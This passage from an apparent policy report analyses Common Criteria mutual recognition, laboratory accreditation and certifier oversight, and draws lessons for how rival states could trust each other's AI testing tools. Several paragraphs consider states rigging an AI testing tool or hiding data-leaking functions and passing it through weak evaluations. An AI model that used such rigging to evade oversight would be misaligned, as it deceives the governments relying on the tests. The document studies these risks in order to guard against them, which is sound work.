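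Laboratories like atsec's sell deep evaluations, so they had a commercial interest in the old ceiling, but their experience of writing profiles still deserves weight. Helmut Kurth's *One year after the Vision Statement* (atsec, 2013) describes 18 months of work on a profile for general-purpose operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on what the systems should do, but hardly at all on how evaluators should check it. The two systems they used as examples had different customers, designs and development methods. When somebody asked whether evaluators of an open-source product could read its source code, one national scheme initially objected that this would "destroy comparability". Barring evaluators from reading the code would have left them knowing less about the product than an attacker could learn from the internet.

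Kurth counted 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website in August 2013, and none was a collaborative protection profile (cPP) under the new plan. His main complaint was that members had never specified how competent laboratories and certification bodies had to be, or supervised them well enough to get comparable results. Lowering the maximum assurance level that members recognize limits how much an accepting state relies on a weak laboratory, but it does not make the laboratory more competent.

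Members ratified the new arrangement in September 2014. Changing the old one required every member's agreement, so the two dissenters presumably agreed in the end. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, evaluations already under way and updates to older certificates could still use the EAL4 ceiling until 8 September 2017.

### What a foreign buyer may count on

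Suppose a Japanese ministry wants to buy TNOR Guard, a Norwegian product that checks messages between two networks. It is certified at EAL4, with flaw remediation and the stricter vulnerability analysis AVA_VAN.4. Because the certificate follows no protection profile, Japan recognises it only up to a ceiling of EAL2. BSI explains that members treat any result above the ceiling as if it were at the ceiling, so AVA_VAN.4 counts as AVA_VAN.2.

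The ministry can rely on Japan's acceptance that competent evaluators examined the basic design, repeated a sample of the developer's tests and found no vulnerability that an attacker with basic potential could exploit. That recognition extends to the flaw remediation requirements, because Article 2 includes them. The Norwegian laboratory also read part of the source code and considered a stronger attacker, but Japan has not committed to treating that work as equal to its own. The ministry's staff may still decide to rely on that work after reading the public report.

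A German ministry can rely on more of the same certificate. Since May 2013, BSI has recognised Norwegian certificates up to EAL4 if a Norwegian laboratory did the evaluation, as one did here. BSI therefore recognises the source code review and the vulnerability analysis up to AVA_VAN.3. Even the European agreement does not cover AVA_VAN.4 for an ordinary software product.

Mutual recognition would likewise not cover the source code review of an AI testing tool with an EAL4 certificate and no cPP. A state worried about hidden functions would need that review but could not rely on the recognition commitment for it.

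Developers still pay for deep evaluations. In February 2026 the official list had 36 products that protect network boundaries, such as firewalls and data diodes (which let data through in only one direction). Of these, 27 had certificates at EAL3 or higher, including two at EAL7+. The list shows no protection profile for any of the 27, and under the CCRA they all count as EAL2.

The low ceiling may also bring back the duplication that the arrangement was meant to end. Waterfall Security Solutions obtained a Dutch certificate for its WF-600 one-way gateway in May 2025 and a Singaporean certificate in August for what appears to be the same revision, both at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5. In 2023, it had also obtained certificates from both countries for version 2 of its WF-500. The company may have had other reasons for certifying twice, but the CCRA did not commit Singapore to accept the Dutch results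 above EAL2.

### European agreements that recognise more

Several groups of European states have set higher ceilings among themselves.

| Arrangement | States that can take part | Highest results recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CCRA, 2014 | Any state that the existing members accept | EAL2, or up to EAL4 under a cPP |
| SOG-IS, 1999 version | European states | EAL7, from named certification bodies |
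| SOG-IS, 2010 version | Members of the EU or the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) | EAL4, or up to EAL7 in technical domains |
| EUCC, applied since February 2025 | EU members | AVA_VAN.5 |
| Franco-German agreement, 2022 | France and Germany | Resistance to an attacker equivalent to AVA_VAN.3 |

The SOG-IS agreement is named after a group of senior European officials for information security. Its 1999 version gave the highest recognition to certificates from Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and from January 2009 to those from the Netherlands as well, according to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*. In 2010 members lowered the general ceiling for recognition to EAL4 and kept higher levels only for technical domains, which are types of product with an agreed way of testing.

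The first domain covers smart cards and similar devices. Attackers can often get hold of these devices, so the hardware has to protect the secrets inside. One company may make the chip, another the operating system and a third the application, so evaluators need common rules for combining their results. SOG-IS made several technical documents mandatory for this domain, including a catalogue of attack methods and rules for scoring how hard an attack is. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, reports that France also has recognition in a second domain, which BSI describes as hardware devices with a security box.

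A certification body must qualify separately for each domain. It must have held its standing at EAL4 for more than a year and have at least three recognised certificates. Other members may then audit the body and its laboratories on site. They may also ask the applicant to analyse products they choose, using the shared attack methods. This tests whether its staff can find weaknesses as well as follow procedures.

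The chips in the EUCLEAK case were products of this kind, and laboratories repeatedly missed their flaw even though the methods these laboratories use are among the most closely aligned in the field. Sharing a list of attacks makes laboratories' verdicts easier to compare, but it can also lead them to miss the same flaw.

#### The EUCC

EU law now provides for recognition between member states. The European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC) builds on the SOG-IS agreement, including its procedures and documents, according to the European Commission's regulation. *EUCC Certification Scheme*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that the scheme is voluntary for companies. EUCC certificates have two grades, "substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high" for AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. These grades are based on the level of vulnerability analysis,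 whereas the CCRA's general ceiling is based on the EAL.

National schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new certificates of their own since the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*. The EUCC also allows purely commercial certification bodies, which SOG-IS had excluded on the grounds that the agreement depended on mutual trust between government organisations. One such body, run by atsec, can issue certificates up to AVA_VAN.4 and has approved two of atsec's own laboratories. Common legal duties now partly replace trust between government agencies.

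That legal basis applies only within the EU. Eurosmart (2024), which represents the smart-card industry, called international recognition a significant uncertainty and urged EU members to uphold the CCRA until the EUCC has an equivalent agreement with other countries.

#### The Franco-German agreement

France and Germany made evaluations easier to compare by fixing the time a laboratory spends. Their agreement, ANSSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022), covers the French CSPN and the German BSZ, two national schemes that are quicker than the Common Criteria. The default is 25 person-days, plus ten if the product's main security functions use cryptography. The laboratory checks that the product does what it claims, tries to break in, reviews the manuals and analyses any cryptography. The developer may not repair the product during the evaluation.

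The time limit makes the effort comparable, but evaluators still decide how to attack. The two agencies planned to meet twice a year to discuss difficulties and develop common methods. Either may refuse a certificate if there is evidence that the process fell short of the agreed requirements, or if one of the countries requires a special method for that product.

The agreement also suggests unusual trust between the two countries. Each recognised certificates the other had issued in the previous 36 months, even if they did not fully meet the new requirements. The agencies left the question of reviewing each other's schemes to a revision two years later.

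The revised *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (ANSSI, 2024) moved the French and German schemes to a common European standard for fixed-time evaluations. It also let the two countries' agencies agree on detailed technical notes that new certificates must follow to be recognized. France and Germany were still the only members, although other EU and EFTA states could join through a further revision.

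### Political ties or shared technical practice

These cases suggest that states accept more from their friends. Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, counted the militarisation of cyberspace among the obstacles to a global standard, along with the standard's rigid framework and rapid changes in technology. A government that sees foreign software as a possible weapon has good reason to be careful about whose certificates it accepts.

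The membership rules support this view. Only EU and EFTA states can join the SOG-IS agreement, so Japan could not join however good its laboratories were. France and Germany probably would not have accepted each other's older certificates on such generous terms if they had not trusted each other. But their agencies had worked together under SOG-IS for more than two decades, so it is hard to say how much of that trust was political.

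Political ties explain the ceilings less well. From 2010, Germany recognised French certificates up to EAL7 for smart cards but only up to EAL4 for firewalls, although its political ties to France were the same in both cases. The four countries with the highest recognition before 2010 lowered the ceiling for most products without any falling-out to explain it. Spain was an EU member throughout, but its certificates were recognised only up to EAL4 in 2010 and gained the higher recognition for smart cards in May 2013, when its standing under the agreement's technical procedure changed.

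The CCRA is further evidence of this. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence more closely than almost any other group of states, but the arrangement sets no higher ceiling for recognition among them than among other members. They may have separate agreements for sensitive government systems, which the 2000 arrangement expressly allowed. At the other extreme, India was already issuing recognised certificates in 2014, and Pakistan was a member that issued none. Pakistan had therefore formally agreed to recognise Indian certificates up to EAL2, subject to the arrangement's exceptions.

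Politics seems to decide which states can join a recognition group, and shared technical practice decides how much the members recognise. The two are partly linked, because states need some trust to build a shared practice. SOG-IS members work out together how to attack smart cards, and a government would be more reluctant to teach such methods to a rival. For AI testing tools, the equivalent would be a joint catalogue of ways to rig a test or hide a function that leaks data.

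Annex K offers rival states a possible route to deeper recognition. Two states could write a cPP for AI testing tools that includes a source code review. They would have to agree on which laboratories were competent and show that laboratories in both countries get the same results. They would not have to be allies, but the European agreements offer no example of hostile states doing this.

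## How laboratories are accredited and certifiers checked

Under the CCRA, a laboratory normally needs accreditation and a licence from the national certification body before it can evaluate products. The certification body has to satisfy experts from other member states. A state that accepts another's certificates depends on how well these checks can detect problems.

### Accreditation and licensing

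Laboratories obtain accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for all testing laboratories, including those that test drinking water or concrete. A laboratory has to show, among other things, that its staff are competent, its methods are valid and nobody can put improper pressure on its results. Because the standard is so general, ISO has published a supplement for laboratories that do Common Criteria work. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 23532-1:2021* (2021) lists accreditation bodies among its intended users, since they need more specific requirements to assess such laboratories.

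A laboratory can keep perfect records and still lack the skill to break into smart cards, so the certification body makes its own judgement before it grants a licence. According to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020), the certification body cannot rely on the laboratory's ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation alone. It needs its own way of checking whether the evaluators understand IT security and the Common Criteria, and whether the laboratory can protect developers' secrets.

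ANSSI's *Licensing of Evaluation Facilities* (2025) describes how France tries out new laboratories before licensing them. The applicant submits evidence of its experience, along with organisation charts showing its place in any parent company. After a preliminary audit, it evaluates a real product under closer supervision than usual. The laboratory must find a customer for this pilot evaluation, which may not be easy, because ANSSI will certify the product only once the laboratory has its licence. ANSSI then audits the laboratory again. If the laboratory passes, ANSSI's director general signs a two-year licence covering only certain types of product.

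If the laboratory later fails to meet requirements, ANSSI issues a deviation report. The laboratory then has a month to agree on a plan to correct the problem or show that no problem exists. After a serious deviation, such as a loss of technical expertise, ANSSI places the laboratory under surveillance without telling anyone else. But it announces suspensions publicly, and it can also withdraw a licence.

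One ground for withdrawing a laboratory's licence is harm to national defence or state security. ANSSI is presumably concerned about leaks and foreign influence, but the clause also shows how much power a government has over the laboratories it licenses. A laboratory that examined its own government's AI testing tool would know that it could lose its licence over an unwelcome verdict.

The CCRA also lets a state establish a laboratory by law instead of having it accredited. This makes sense for a government laboratory that predates the arrangement, but it removes a check by an organisation outside the certification scheme. Even accreditation gives a rival state limited assurance, because the accreditation body only needs official recognition from the laboratory's own country.

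### Requirements on the certification body

Certification bodies must meet the requirements in Annex C of the CCRA. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, counts as evidence that they do. A state may also establish its certification body by law, as long as the body meets Annex C.

Annex C requires a certification body to have permanent staff who answer to a senior executive and are free from undue influence by anyone with a commercial or financial interest in the certification. The body must disclose how it is funded and have procedures for settling disputes and withdrawing certificates. It must also keep records for at least five years, in enough detail for an outsider to trace the course of each certification.

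The impartiality rule covers financial pressure but not political pressure. This is a serious gap for AI testing tools, because the strongest pressure on a certification body would probably come from its own government. According to *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, the national authority is typically the defensive arm of the country's signals intelligence agency. Such an agency may care a great deal about what a testing tool reports even if it has no financial interest in the tool.

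According to the Swedish certification body CSEC's *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), a government entity has to perform or supervise every certification under the CCRA, so purely commercial certification bodies cannot take part on their own. This requirement became awkward when the EU handed new certifications to private bodies in early 2026. The CCRA's management committee had already agreed in March 2025 to let a private body put the CCRA mark on its certificates if a government body licenses it and reviews each certificate.

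In Sweden, a private body that wants this licence must submit the complete results of a pilot certification. For each later certificate, CSEC, the government reviewer, receives the security target, the certification report and the laboratory's confidential technical report. If CSEC finds a problem, it refuses the CCRA mark. The certificate then remains valid in Europe but isn't recognised by countries such as Japan or Canada.

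### How a new certification body gains recognition

A state can join the CCRA as a consuming participant, which recognises other members' certificates but issues none that they have to recognise. To become an authorising participant, whose certificates the others recognise, it has to pass a *shadow certification*, in which experienced certifiers from other members watch the applicant supervise real evaluations.

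The state first applies in writing to the chair of the management committee. It agrees to pay all the visitors' costs, whether or not the application succeeds, and offers at least two product evaluations for review. The evaluations may be unfinished, but the laboratory must have analysed most of the evidence. The state also supplies documents in English about its certification body, including the quality manual, the rules for licensing laboratories and the procedures for protecting commercial secrets.

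The applicant must state how its national laws affect evaluations and the recognition of certificates. It must also declare that no law or official order gives it, or the products it certifies, an unfair advantage, or would otherwise frustrate the arrangement. A government that had secretly ordered its certification body to pass a product could still sign this declaration, and the visitors would have little chance of proving it false.

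The visiting team has at least two experts, each with two or more years of experience as a certifier. They start reading the applicant's procedures about four weeks before the visit and spend up to two weeks on site. They choose one of the candidate evaluations to examine closely and turn to the others if it doesn't cover everything they need. They read the laboratory's work plan and technical reports alongside the certifier's comments, check how the two sides resolved disagreements, and interview the certifiers. If the laboratory and the certifier meet during the visit, the team should attend.

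The experts examine how the laboratory is supervised, but under the procedure they must not independently review the laboratory's own work, because ISO/IEC 17025 covers it. They judge only whether the laboratory's reports were good enough for the certifier to tell that the laboratory had followed the proper method. The applicant only has to describe how it satisfies itself that its laboratories are competent.

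The applicant may also withhold some material, and can provide a version of a sensitive document with the secrets removed. If some visitors lack permission to enter a secure area, the team should avoid sending in only the others. This keeps the experts' access equal, but the presence of one expert of a distrusted nationality could reduce what the whole team sees.

The team concludes that the applicant is compliant, conditionally compliant or non-compliant. An applicant with faults to correct has 30 days to propose remedies and six months to carry them out. Once an executive subcommittee agrees that no issues remain, the management committee holds a 75-day ballot. Acceptance requires unanimous consent, so a single member can keep out a new certification body for political reasons even if the experts found nothing wrong.

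### Periodic assessment

Once a certification body has been admitted, the CCRA provides for a similar review at least every five years. The assessors look at the certification of at least two products. The review is called a *voluntary* periodic assessment because the state under review must consent in writing and can withdraw its consent.

The requirement for consent is understandable, since the CCRA is not a treaty and nobody can force a member to accept inspectors. A refusal would also make other members suspicious, and they could start to give that state's certificates less weight. But a state with something to hide is the most likely to withdraw its consent, so states bound by an AI agreement might want more than inspections by consent.

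The private certification bodies in the EU also have to take part in reviews. CSEC expects a review to involve at least one certificate from each private body it licenses, interviews with that body's certifiers and possibly a visit to its premises.

### Incompetence and deliberate passes

These checks are reasonably good at finding incompetence. An expert who reads a whole file can see that a laboratory's tests missed half the security functions, or that a certifier raised a serious doubt and then forgot about it. Interviews can expose staff who don't understand the method. Comparing files can reveal that a certification body treats its laboratories differently. Such failings tend to affect many evaluations, so even a small sample has a fair chance of including an affected one.

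Deliberately passing one product that should fail is much harder to detect. If a certification body issues 40 certificates a year, or 200 in five years, a review of two chosen at random has a 1% chance of including any particular one. The chance is lower in a shadow certification, because the applicant proposes the candidates and has no reason to propose a file it has tampered with.

Even if the assessors picked the right file, they might see nothing wrong. If a state wanted to pass a rigged AI testing tool, the laboratory could do everything the method required and leave one flaw out of its report. The file would look much like those for Infineon's chips, whose flaw the laboratories apparently missed in good faith. To tell a deliberate omission from an honest mistake, the assessors would have to examine the product themselves, which is the work that recognition is supposed to save.

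### The laboratory's customer

Most laboratories face a more ordinary temptation, to keep their customers happy. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) trace the problem to a departure from a 1970 report on computer security, written for the US Department of Defense by a task force that Willis Ware chaired. The report recommended that experts inspect a system on behalf of the "Responsible Authority", the head of the department that would operate it. The party that needed the system to be secure would then also control the inspection, including how long it took.

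The NSA's evaluations under the Orange Book followed this principle, but Anderson writes that each one could take two or three years. The European criteria, ITSEC, moved the work to commercial laboratories that the developer chose and paid, and the Common Criteria kept this model. Developers got faster results, but they could shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions or charged the least. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business because of those standards.

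Developers can also shop between countries. Anderson describes German evaluations as almost impossibly difficult and Dutch ones as moderate, and accuses Spain and Hungary of letting their laboratories be too lenient with customers. By Anderson's account, an evaluation in Germany costs perhaps three times as much as one in Hungary. Anderson offers no measurements, and outsiders would find these differences hard to measure because the technical reports are secret. Anderson adds that nobody fixes the problem because nobody within the system can complain publicly without causing a diplomatic incident. If Anderson is right, the periodic assessments have not done enough to make the schemes consistent, even though they should be able to find this sort of fault.

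Laboratories can be licensed by more than one country. Common Criteria's *Licensed Laboratories* has nearly 80 entries under 17 countries, and several companies appear more than once. The German company TÜViT holds licences from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Qatar. All four laboratories that Qatar licenses are based abroad, in Germany, Italy and Turkey. A company with several licences has more to lose from a scandal, since one certification body's doubts could spread to the others. But it can also offer developers a choice of certification bodies, which gives those bodies a reason to be accommodating.

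Many buyers want the certificate more than the security, so they may have little reason to object to weak evaluations. According to Anderson, evaluation schemes ended up as a "liability shield", especially in the public sector and in regulated industries such as banking. If a certified product fails, the official who bought it can say that it met the required standard. The developer, the laboratory and the buyer can therefore all be content with an easy evaluation, even though it leaves other people bearing the risk.

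The Ware report also recommended that experts certify each installation as well as the system's design, to confirm that the safeguards were present and working where people would use them. The Common Criteria leave out this check. Murdoch and colleagues think the idea remains valuable, because a certificate for a design cannot show that a particular system is secure. An AI testing tool would need such a check whenever it ran on machines belonging to the state under inspection.

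### Payment terminals

The terminals on which shoppers type their PINs are the best example of somebody else bearing the risk. A protection profile required these terminals to resist the addition of a device that taps the PIN, either by detecting the attack or by responding to it automatically. Murdoch and colleagues found that several terminals on the market failed to do this.

Ingenico advertised that its i3300 payment terminal had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. An attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back had room for a device to tap the line. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks on the terminal before researchers published this one.

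The researchers tried to find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal and asked for the certification report. They got neither, although both should be public for a Common Criteria certificate. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal but had never sent the results to a government certification body. APACS, which represented British banks, ran its own scheme and called the devices it approved "Common Criteria evaluated" rather than "certified". Few shoppers would notice the difference, and according to the researchers, vendors still claimed that their devices were certified.

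GCHQ, the British intelligence agency then responsible for Common Criteria certificates, declined to step in. According to Anderson, it said this wasn't its problem because nobody had registered the evaluation with it or claimed that the devices were "CC certified".

When customers disputed a withdrawal, banks sometimes accused them of carelessness or even fraud, and asked courts to treat the equipment's certification as evidence. Murdoch and colleagues say the banks often kept the certification reports secret, so the customers' experts could not look for gaps in the testing.

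The case is weaker evidence against the Common Criteria than it first seems. The terminal never went through the step in which a government body reviews the laboratory's work, so the case cannot show that the review fails. It arguably supports the review, because a laboratory working without one passed a terminal that criminals could defeat with a paperclip. It is also evidence against the idea that a licence alone keeps a laboratory careful.

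An accepting state would be in much the same position as the bank's customer if another government chose the laboratory and kept the technical report. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the type of certification, its level or the laboratory when outsiders have to rely on the result.

### Government oversight and lost licences

Defenders of commercial laboratories reply that although the developer pays the laboratory, a government body decides whether to issue the certificate and earns nothing from approving it. The same body can revoke the laboratory's licence, which should discourage the laboratory from passing products carelessly.

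The threat of losing a licence works only if laboratories believe it. As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence under the Common Criteria or FIPS 140, and Anderson writes that it never happened under ITSEC. This does not prove that the authorities were lax, since in France a laboratory in trouble may spend months under confidential surveillance or give up part of its licence, and a failing one can decide not to renew. But a penalty that nobody has seen applied probably deters less than one that has been applied in a few well-known cases.

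A related American programme did suspend a laboratory. SysTest Labs of Denver tested voting machines, for which it needed accreditation from NVLAP, a programme run by NIST, and separate approval from the Election Assistance Commission. NVLAP's assessors visited the laboratory in 2008 and found, according to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008), that unqualified staff had carried out some of the tests and that SysTest had not properly documented and validated its methods. The commission was also concerned that SysTest had let a manufacturer play an improper role in certifying its own machines.

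NVLAP suspended SysTest Labs' accreditation on 28 October 2008, according to NIST's *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs 10-28-08* (2008). The next day the Election Assistance Commission gave notice that it intended to do the same, because its rules required laboratories to keep their NVLAP accreditation, according to its letter *Suspension of Accreditation* (2008). The commission approved a plan of remedies in November and lifted the suspension on 5 March 2009, according to its *EAC Accredited Test Laboratories*.

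The SysTest case shows that accreditation can have real consequences, and that an on-site visit can find unqualified staff and perhaps a customer with too much influence. SysTest left evidence of both problems. A laboratory that quietly overlooked one flaw at its government's request would leave much less evidence, and the body with the power to suspend it might be the one that made the request.

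Government oversight can also weaken without any secret order. Anderson's example is the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had come to see its role as supporting the country's only maker of large airliners, and it let Boeing's own engineers take over much of the safety certification. After the second crash, regulators in other countries began to ground the aircraft without waiting for the FAA.

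## National exceptions and the states outside the arrangement

The regulators who grounded the 737 Max stopped relying on another country's certification once they no longer trusted it. CCRA members can similarly stop relying on a foreign certificate, and the arrangement gives them several grounds for doing so.

### Grounds for refusing a certificate

Article 3 lets a member refuse a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national, international or European Union law. If a product is meant to protect classified information, the member may refuse the certificate for that use alone. A defence ministry can therefore reject a certified firewall for its secret network and still buy the same model for its public website.

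Under Article 11, if Canada, for example, doubts a certificate that Malaysia has issued, the two should try to settle the matter. If they fail, Canada may decline to recognise the disputed certificates. Under Annex K, a member can also insist on cryptography that its own authorities have approved.

A member can also leave, and Article 16 requires only that it notify the others in writing. Under Article 18 the arrangement is not binding, and neither was the 2000 version. Neither another government nor the company that paid for the evaluation can take a government to court for ignoring a certificate, although Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026) describes the CCRA as a treaty.

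The exception for conflicts with law is broader than it looks, because governments make their own laws. A state that wants to keep out some kind of foreign-certified product can pass a rule requiring domestic certification and then cite it under Article 3. Other members might object, but they would have little basis in the text for doing so.

The exception for classified information would cause more trouble in an AI agreement. Governments are likely to classify the weights of their most capable models and any test tasks that deal with weapons. If two rival states copied Article 3 into their agreement, each could refuse the other's certified AI testing tool for the models the agreement was meant to cover. They would have to narrow the exception or drop it.

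### The American approved list

The United States has long accepted foreign certificates in principle. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), part of the NSA, runs the US certification scheme. In a statement archived in January 2009, NIAP confirmed that the United States recognised other members' certificates up to EAL4, the ceiling at the time. It had also stopped listing foreign-certified products on its website because the international Common Criteria site already listed them.

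American military and intelligence buyers follow a stricter rule. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems*, a brochure for buyers and vendors, quotes Policy 11 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). As revised in June 2013, the policy requires that every commercial security product bought to protect information on a national security system comply with NIAP's programme. These systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons, and those that hold classified information. The brochure also says that vendors can often have a product evaluated once and then sell it worldwide.

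Buyers comply with the policy by choosing from NIAP's Product Compliant List. To be listed, a product must conform exactly to a NIAP-approved protection profile. Its security target must contain what the profile requires and may not add claims the profile doesn't provide for. *US NIAP Overview*, a slide deck by NIAP's director (Rolf, 2025), reports 52 profiles and more than 250 listed products. Of the 81 evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year, 48% were of network devices and 26% were of application software.

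Exact conformance excludes some products that laboratories have examined thoroughly. TNOR Guard, the Norwegian message filter certified at EAL4, follows no profile, so an American command centre could not find it on the list. A simpler firewall with a shallower evaluation could be listed if it followed the right profile.

NIAP also requires American evidence for some of the cryptography. According to Rolf, products need certificates from NIST programmes for their encryption algorithms and their source of random numbers. The second requirement has good technical reasons behind it, since poor randomness compromised Taiwan's identity cards. But a foreign laboratory's own tests of these functions do not replace the NIST certificates.

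Whether any of this departs from the CCRA is debatable. In NIAP's favour, the profile requirement applies to American products too, so a foreign certificate is formally no worse off than a domestic one. Many of the approved profiles are also collaborative ones that other members helped to write. The United States can also cite Article 3, either because a system holds classified information or because CNSS Policy 11 is a national rule. This defence is weakest for foreign products that do follow an approved profile.

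### What a product certified in Sweden still had to do

CSEC's *Scheme Note 21* (2019) explains how a developer could get a product certified in Sweden onto the American list. Before the evaluation began, CSEC, Sweden's certification body, had to tell NIAP the product's name, its vendor, the start date and the profile. The two bodies could exchange information during the evaluation.

The laboratory then evaluated the product against the profile. The Swedish certifier checked that the laboratory had taken into account NIAP's "Technical Decisions", which are rulings on how to read or correct particular profiles. The certifier also assessed whether the security target matched the profile exactly, but CSEC made no commitment to NIAP or the developer on that point.

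With the Swedish certificate in hand, the developer, or whoever else wanted the listing, had to send NIAP five documents:

- the security target
- the instructions for administrators
- the certification report
- the certificate
- an Assurance Activity Report, which sets out how the laboratory carried out the checks in the profile

CSEC, the Swedish certification body, did not review the last of these, saying it had no authority to decide which products went on the American list. NIAP therefore received a report on the laboratory's work that CSEC had not vouched for.

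NIAP could then conduct its own further reviews. If NIAP found that part of the evaluation needed changing, the laboratory might have to redo that part and CSEC might have to issue a new decision, for which it could charge another fee. CSEC warned developers that a Swedish certificate did not automatically lead to a listing and that CSEC had no influence over NIAP's decision.

This falls well short of accepting a certificate without looking at the product again. NIAP did not repeat the whole evaluation, and a developer whose paperwork was in order might have had little extra to do. But NIAP kept the final decision and could reopen a Swedish laboratory's work after Sweden had approved it, even though Sweden and the United States were close partners in 2019 and had no reason to suspect each other of falsifying a firewall certificate.

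The EU's common scheme has since replaced Sweden's, so the details of the note no longer apply. The American list still works on the same principle.

### Products for classified information

The NSA keeps a further list for products that protect classified information. The list is part of its Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) programme, in which agencies combine ordinary commercial products instead of buying equipment built specially for the government. The NSA adds a product to the *CSfC Components List* only after it has appeared on NIAP's list, whether an American or a foreign laboratory tested it. The NSA also requires some features that are optional for NIAP.

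The vendor also has to sign an agreement to fix vulnerabilities promptly. The NSA then decides case by case, considering everything it knows about the product, including the vendor's record of fixing flaws, its supply chain and any "foreign ownership, control or influence". A product therefore needs a certificate to join this list, but a certificate doesn't guarantee it a place, and the NSA may rely on information the vendor never sees.

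A product can be listed even if its laboratory or vendor is foreign. The current list includes a Juniper firewall, networking software from HPE and a secure connection program from Northrop Grumman, all tested by Teron Labs in Canberra. It also includes several generations of Samsung phones. The first three products pair American vendors with an Australian laboratory, and the phones pair a South Korean vendor with an American one. Australia and South Korea are both allies of the United States, so these cases show that the NSA will use foreign work under its own conditions, but they are weak evidence of how it would treat a laboratory or vendor from a rival state.

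The NSA avoids relying on a single certified product, even from a friendly vendor. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) program normally protects data with two independent layers, traditionally from two manufacturers. The NSA now allows both layers to come from one manufacturer if the company can show that the two products have significantly different code and that using a single supplier adds no supply-chain risk. A flaw that laboratories missed in one layer should then leave the other intact, even if no one has discovered it yet. This is a sensible precaution given the record of certified products.

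### Domestic testing in India and elsewhere

India issues certificates that every other member is supposed to recognise. According to Onmanorama, it has been an authorising participant since September 2013, and a meeting in Tokyo in April 2026 confirmed it until 2028 as chair of the development board, which looks after the technical rules.

For telecom equipment, though, India has pursued domestic testing. Licence conditions from 2011 required operators to install only equipment tested against recognised security standards, including ISO/IEC 15408, the Common Criteria. From April 2013, only Indian laboratories were to do the testing. The government postponed that deadline several times, and in 2017 it issued rules that made testing and certification in India compulsory for telecom equipment. It has since written its own security requirements for individual types of equipment, such as routers.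 A vendor with a German certificate for a router still has to satisfy the Indian rules before selling it to an Indian operator.

National Board of Trade Sweden's *The Cyber Effect* (2018) found that regulators often add national requirements to the international standards, or replace the standards with them, citing national security. The agency attributes the problem partly to the standards, which are generic and leave gaps that each country fills in its own way. As a result, one product may face different security requirements in each market.

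National Board of Trade Sweden accepts that a country may need to conceal how it protects its most sensitive systems, which is hard to do with a published international standard. But concealed requirements are also an ideal cover for protectionism, because a foreign company cannot tell whether a requirement answers a real threat or protects a local competitor. Companies have had to adapt to such rules. Governments had complained about IT security rules at the World Trade Organization, but as of 2018 none of these complaints had become a formal dispute. The Board thinks this is probably because national security is so difficult to argue about in legal terms.

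Neither the CCRA nor trade law has done much to stop a member from demanding its own tests. Recognition has lasted because it lets members' vendors sell abroad and gives their ministries more products to choose from. States bound by an AI agreement would benefit less, since an AI testing tool is unlikely to earn much in exports. Their main reason to accept a foreign tool would be that the agreement could not work otherwise.

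### Who belongs to the arrangement

The Common Criteria Portal listed 36 members in August 2026, half of them authorising and half consuming participants.

| Role | Members |
|---|---|
| Authorising (18) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, the United States |
| Consuming (18) | Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Slovakia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom |

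China and Russia are the obvious countries missing from the arrangement. Most of the authorising participants are American allies, and the others, such as India, Malaysia and Singapore, have reasonably good relations with the United States.

All of the recent growth has been among consuming participants. In January 2019, according to announcements by Common Criteria, the arrangement had 30 members, 18 of which issued certificates. The United Kingdom and New Zealand have since stopped issuing them, while Poland and Qatar have started, so the number is still 18. Meanwhile, the number of consuming participants rose from 12 to 18. Joining as a consumer takes little work, since the state needs no laboratories and no visiting team has to inspect its certification body.

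Several members have hostile or very poor relations with one another. India and Pakistan fought a brief armed conflict in May 2025. Greece and Turkey have disputed their sea borders for decades, and Turkey has no diplomatic relations with Cyprus. Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel.

In each of these pairs, only one state issues certificates. Pakistan is supposed to recognise Indian certificates, but India has no Pakistani ones to recognise. Greece and Cyprus are in the same position towards Turkey, and Israel towards Malaysia. When Cyprus joined in July 2025, its Digital Security Authority announced that the country would recognise Common Criteria certificates, and Turkey is one of the countries that issue them. None of these pairs is therefore an example of recognition in both directions, which an AI agreement between rivals would probably need.

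The membership list also doesn't show whether anyone acts on this recognition. A Pakistani ministry may never have considered an Indian-certified product, or it may have rejected such products without having to explain why. Recognition does not oblige a government to buy anything, and members do not have to report which certificates their ministries relied on. A government gives up very little by joining if it can avoid its rival's products.

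### Why Britain stopped issuing certificates

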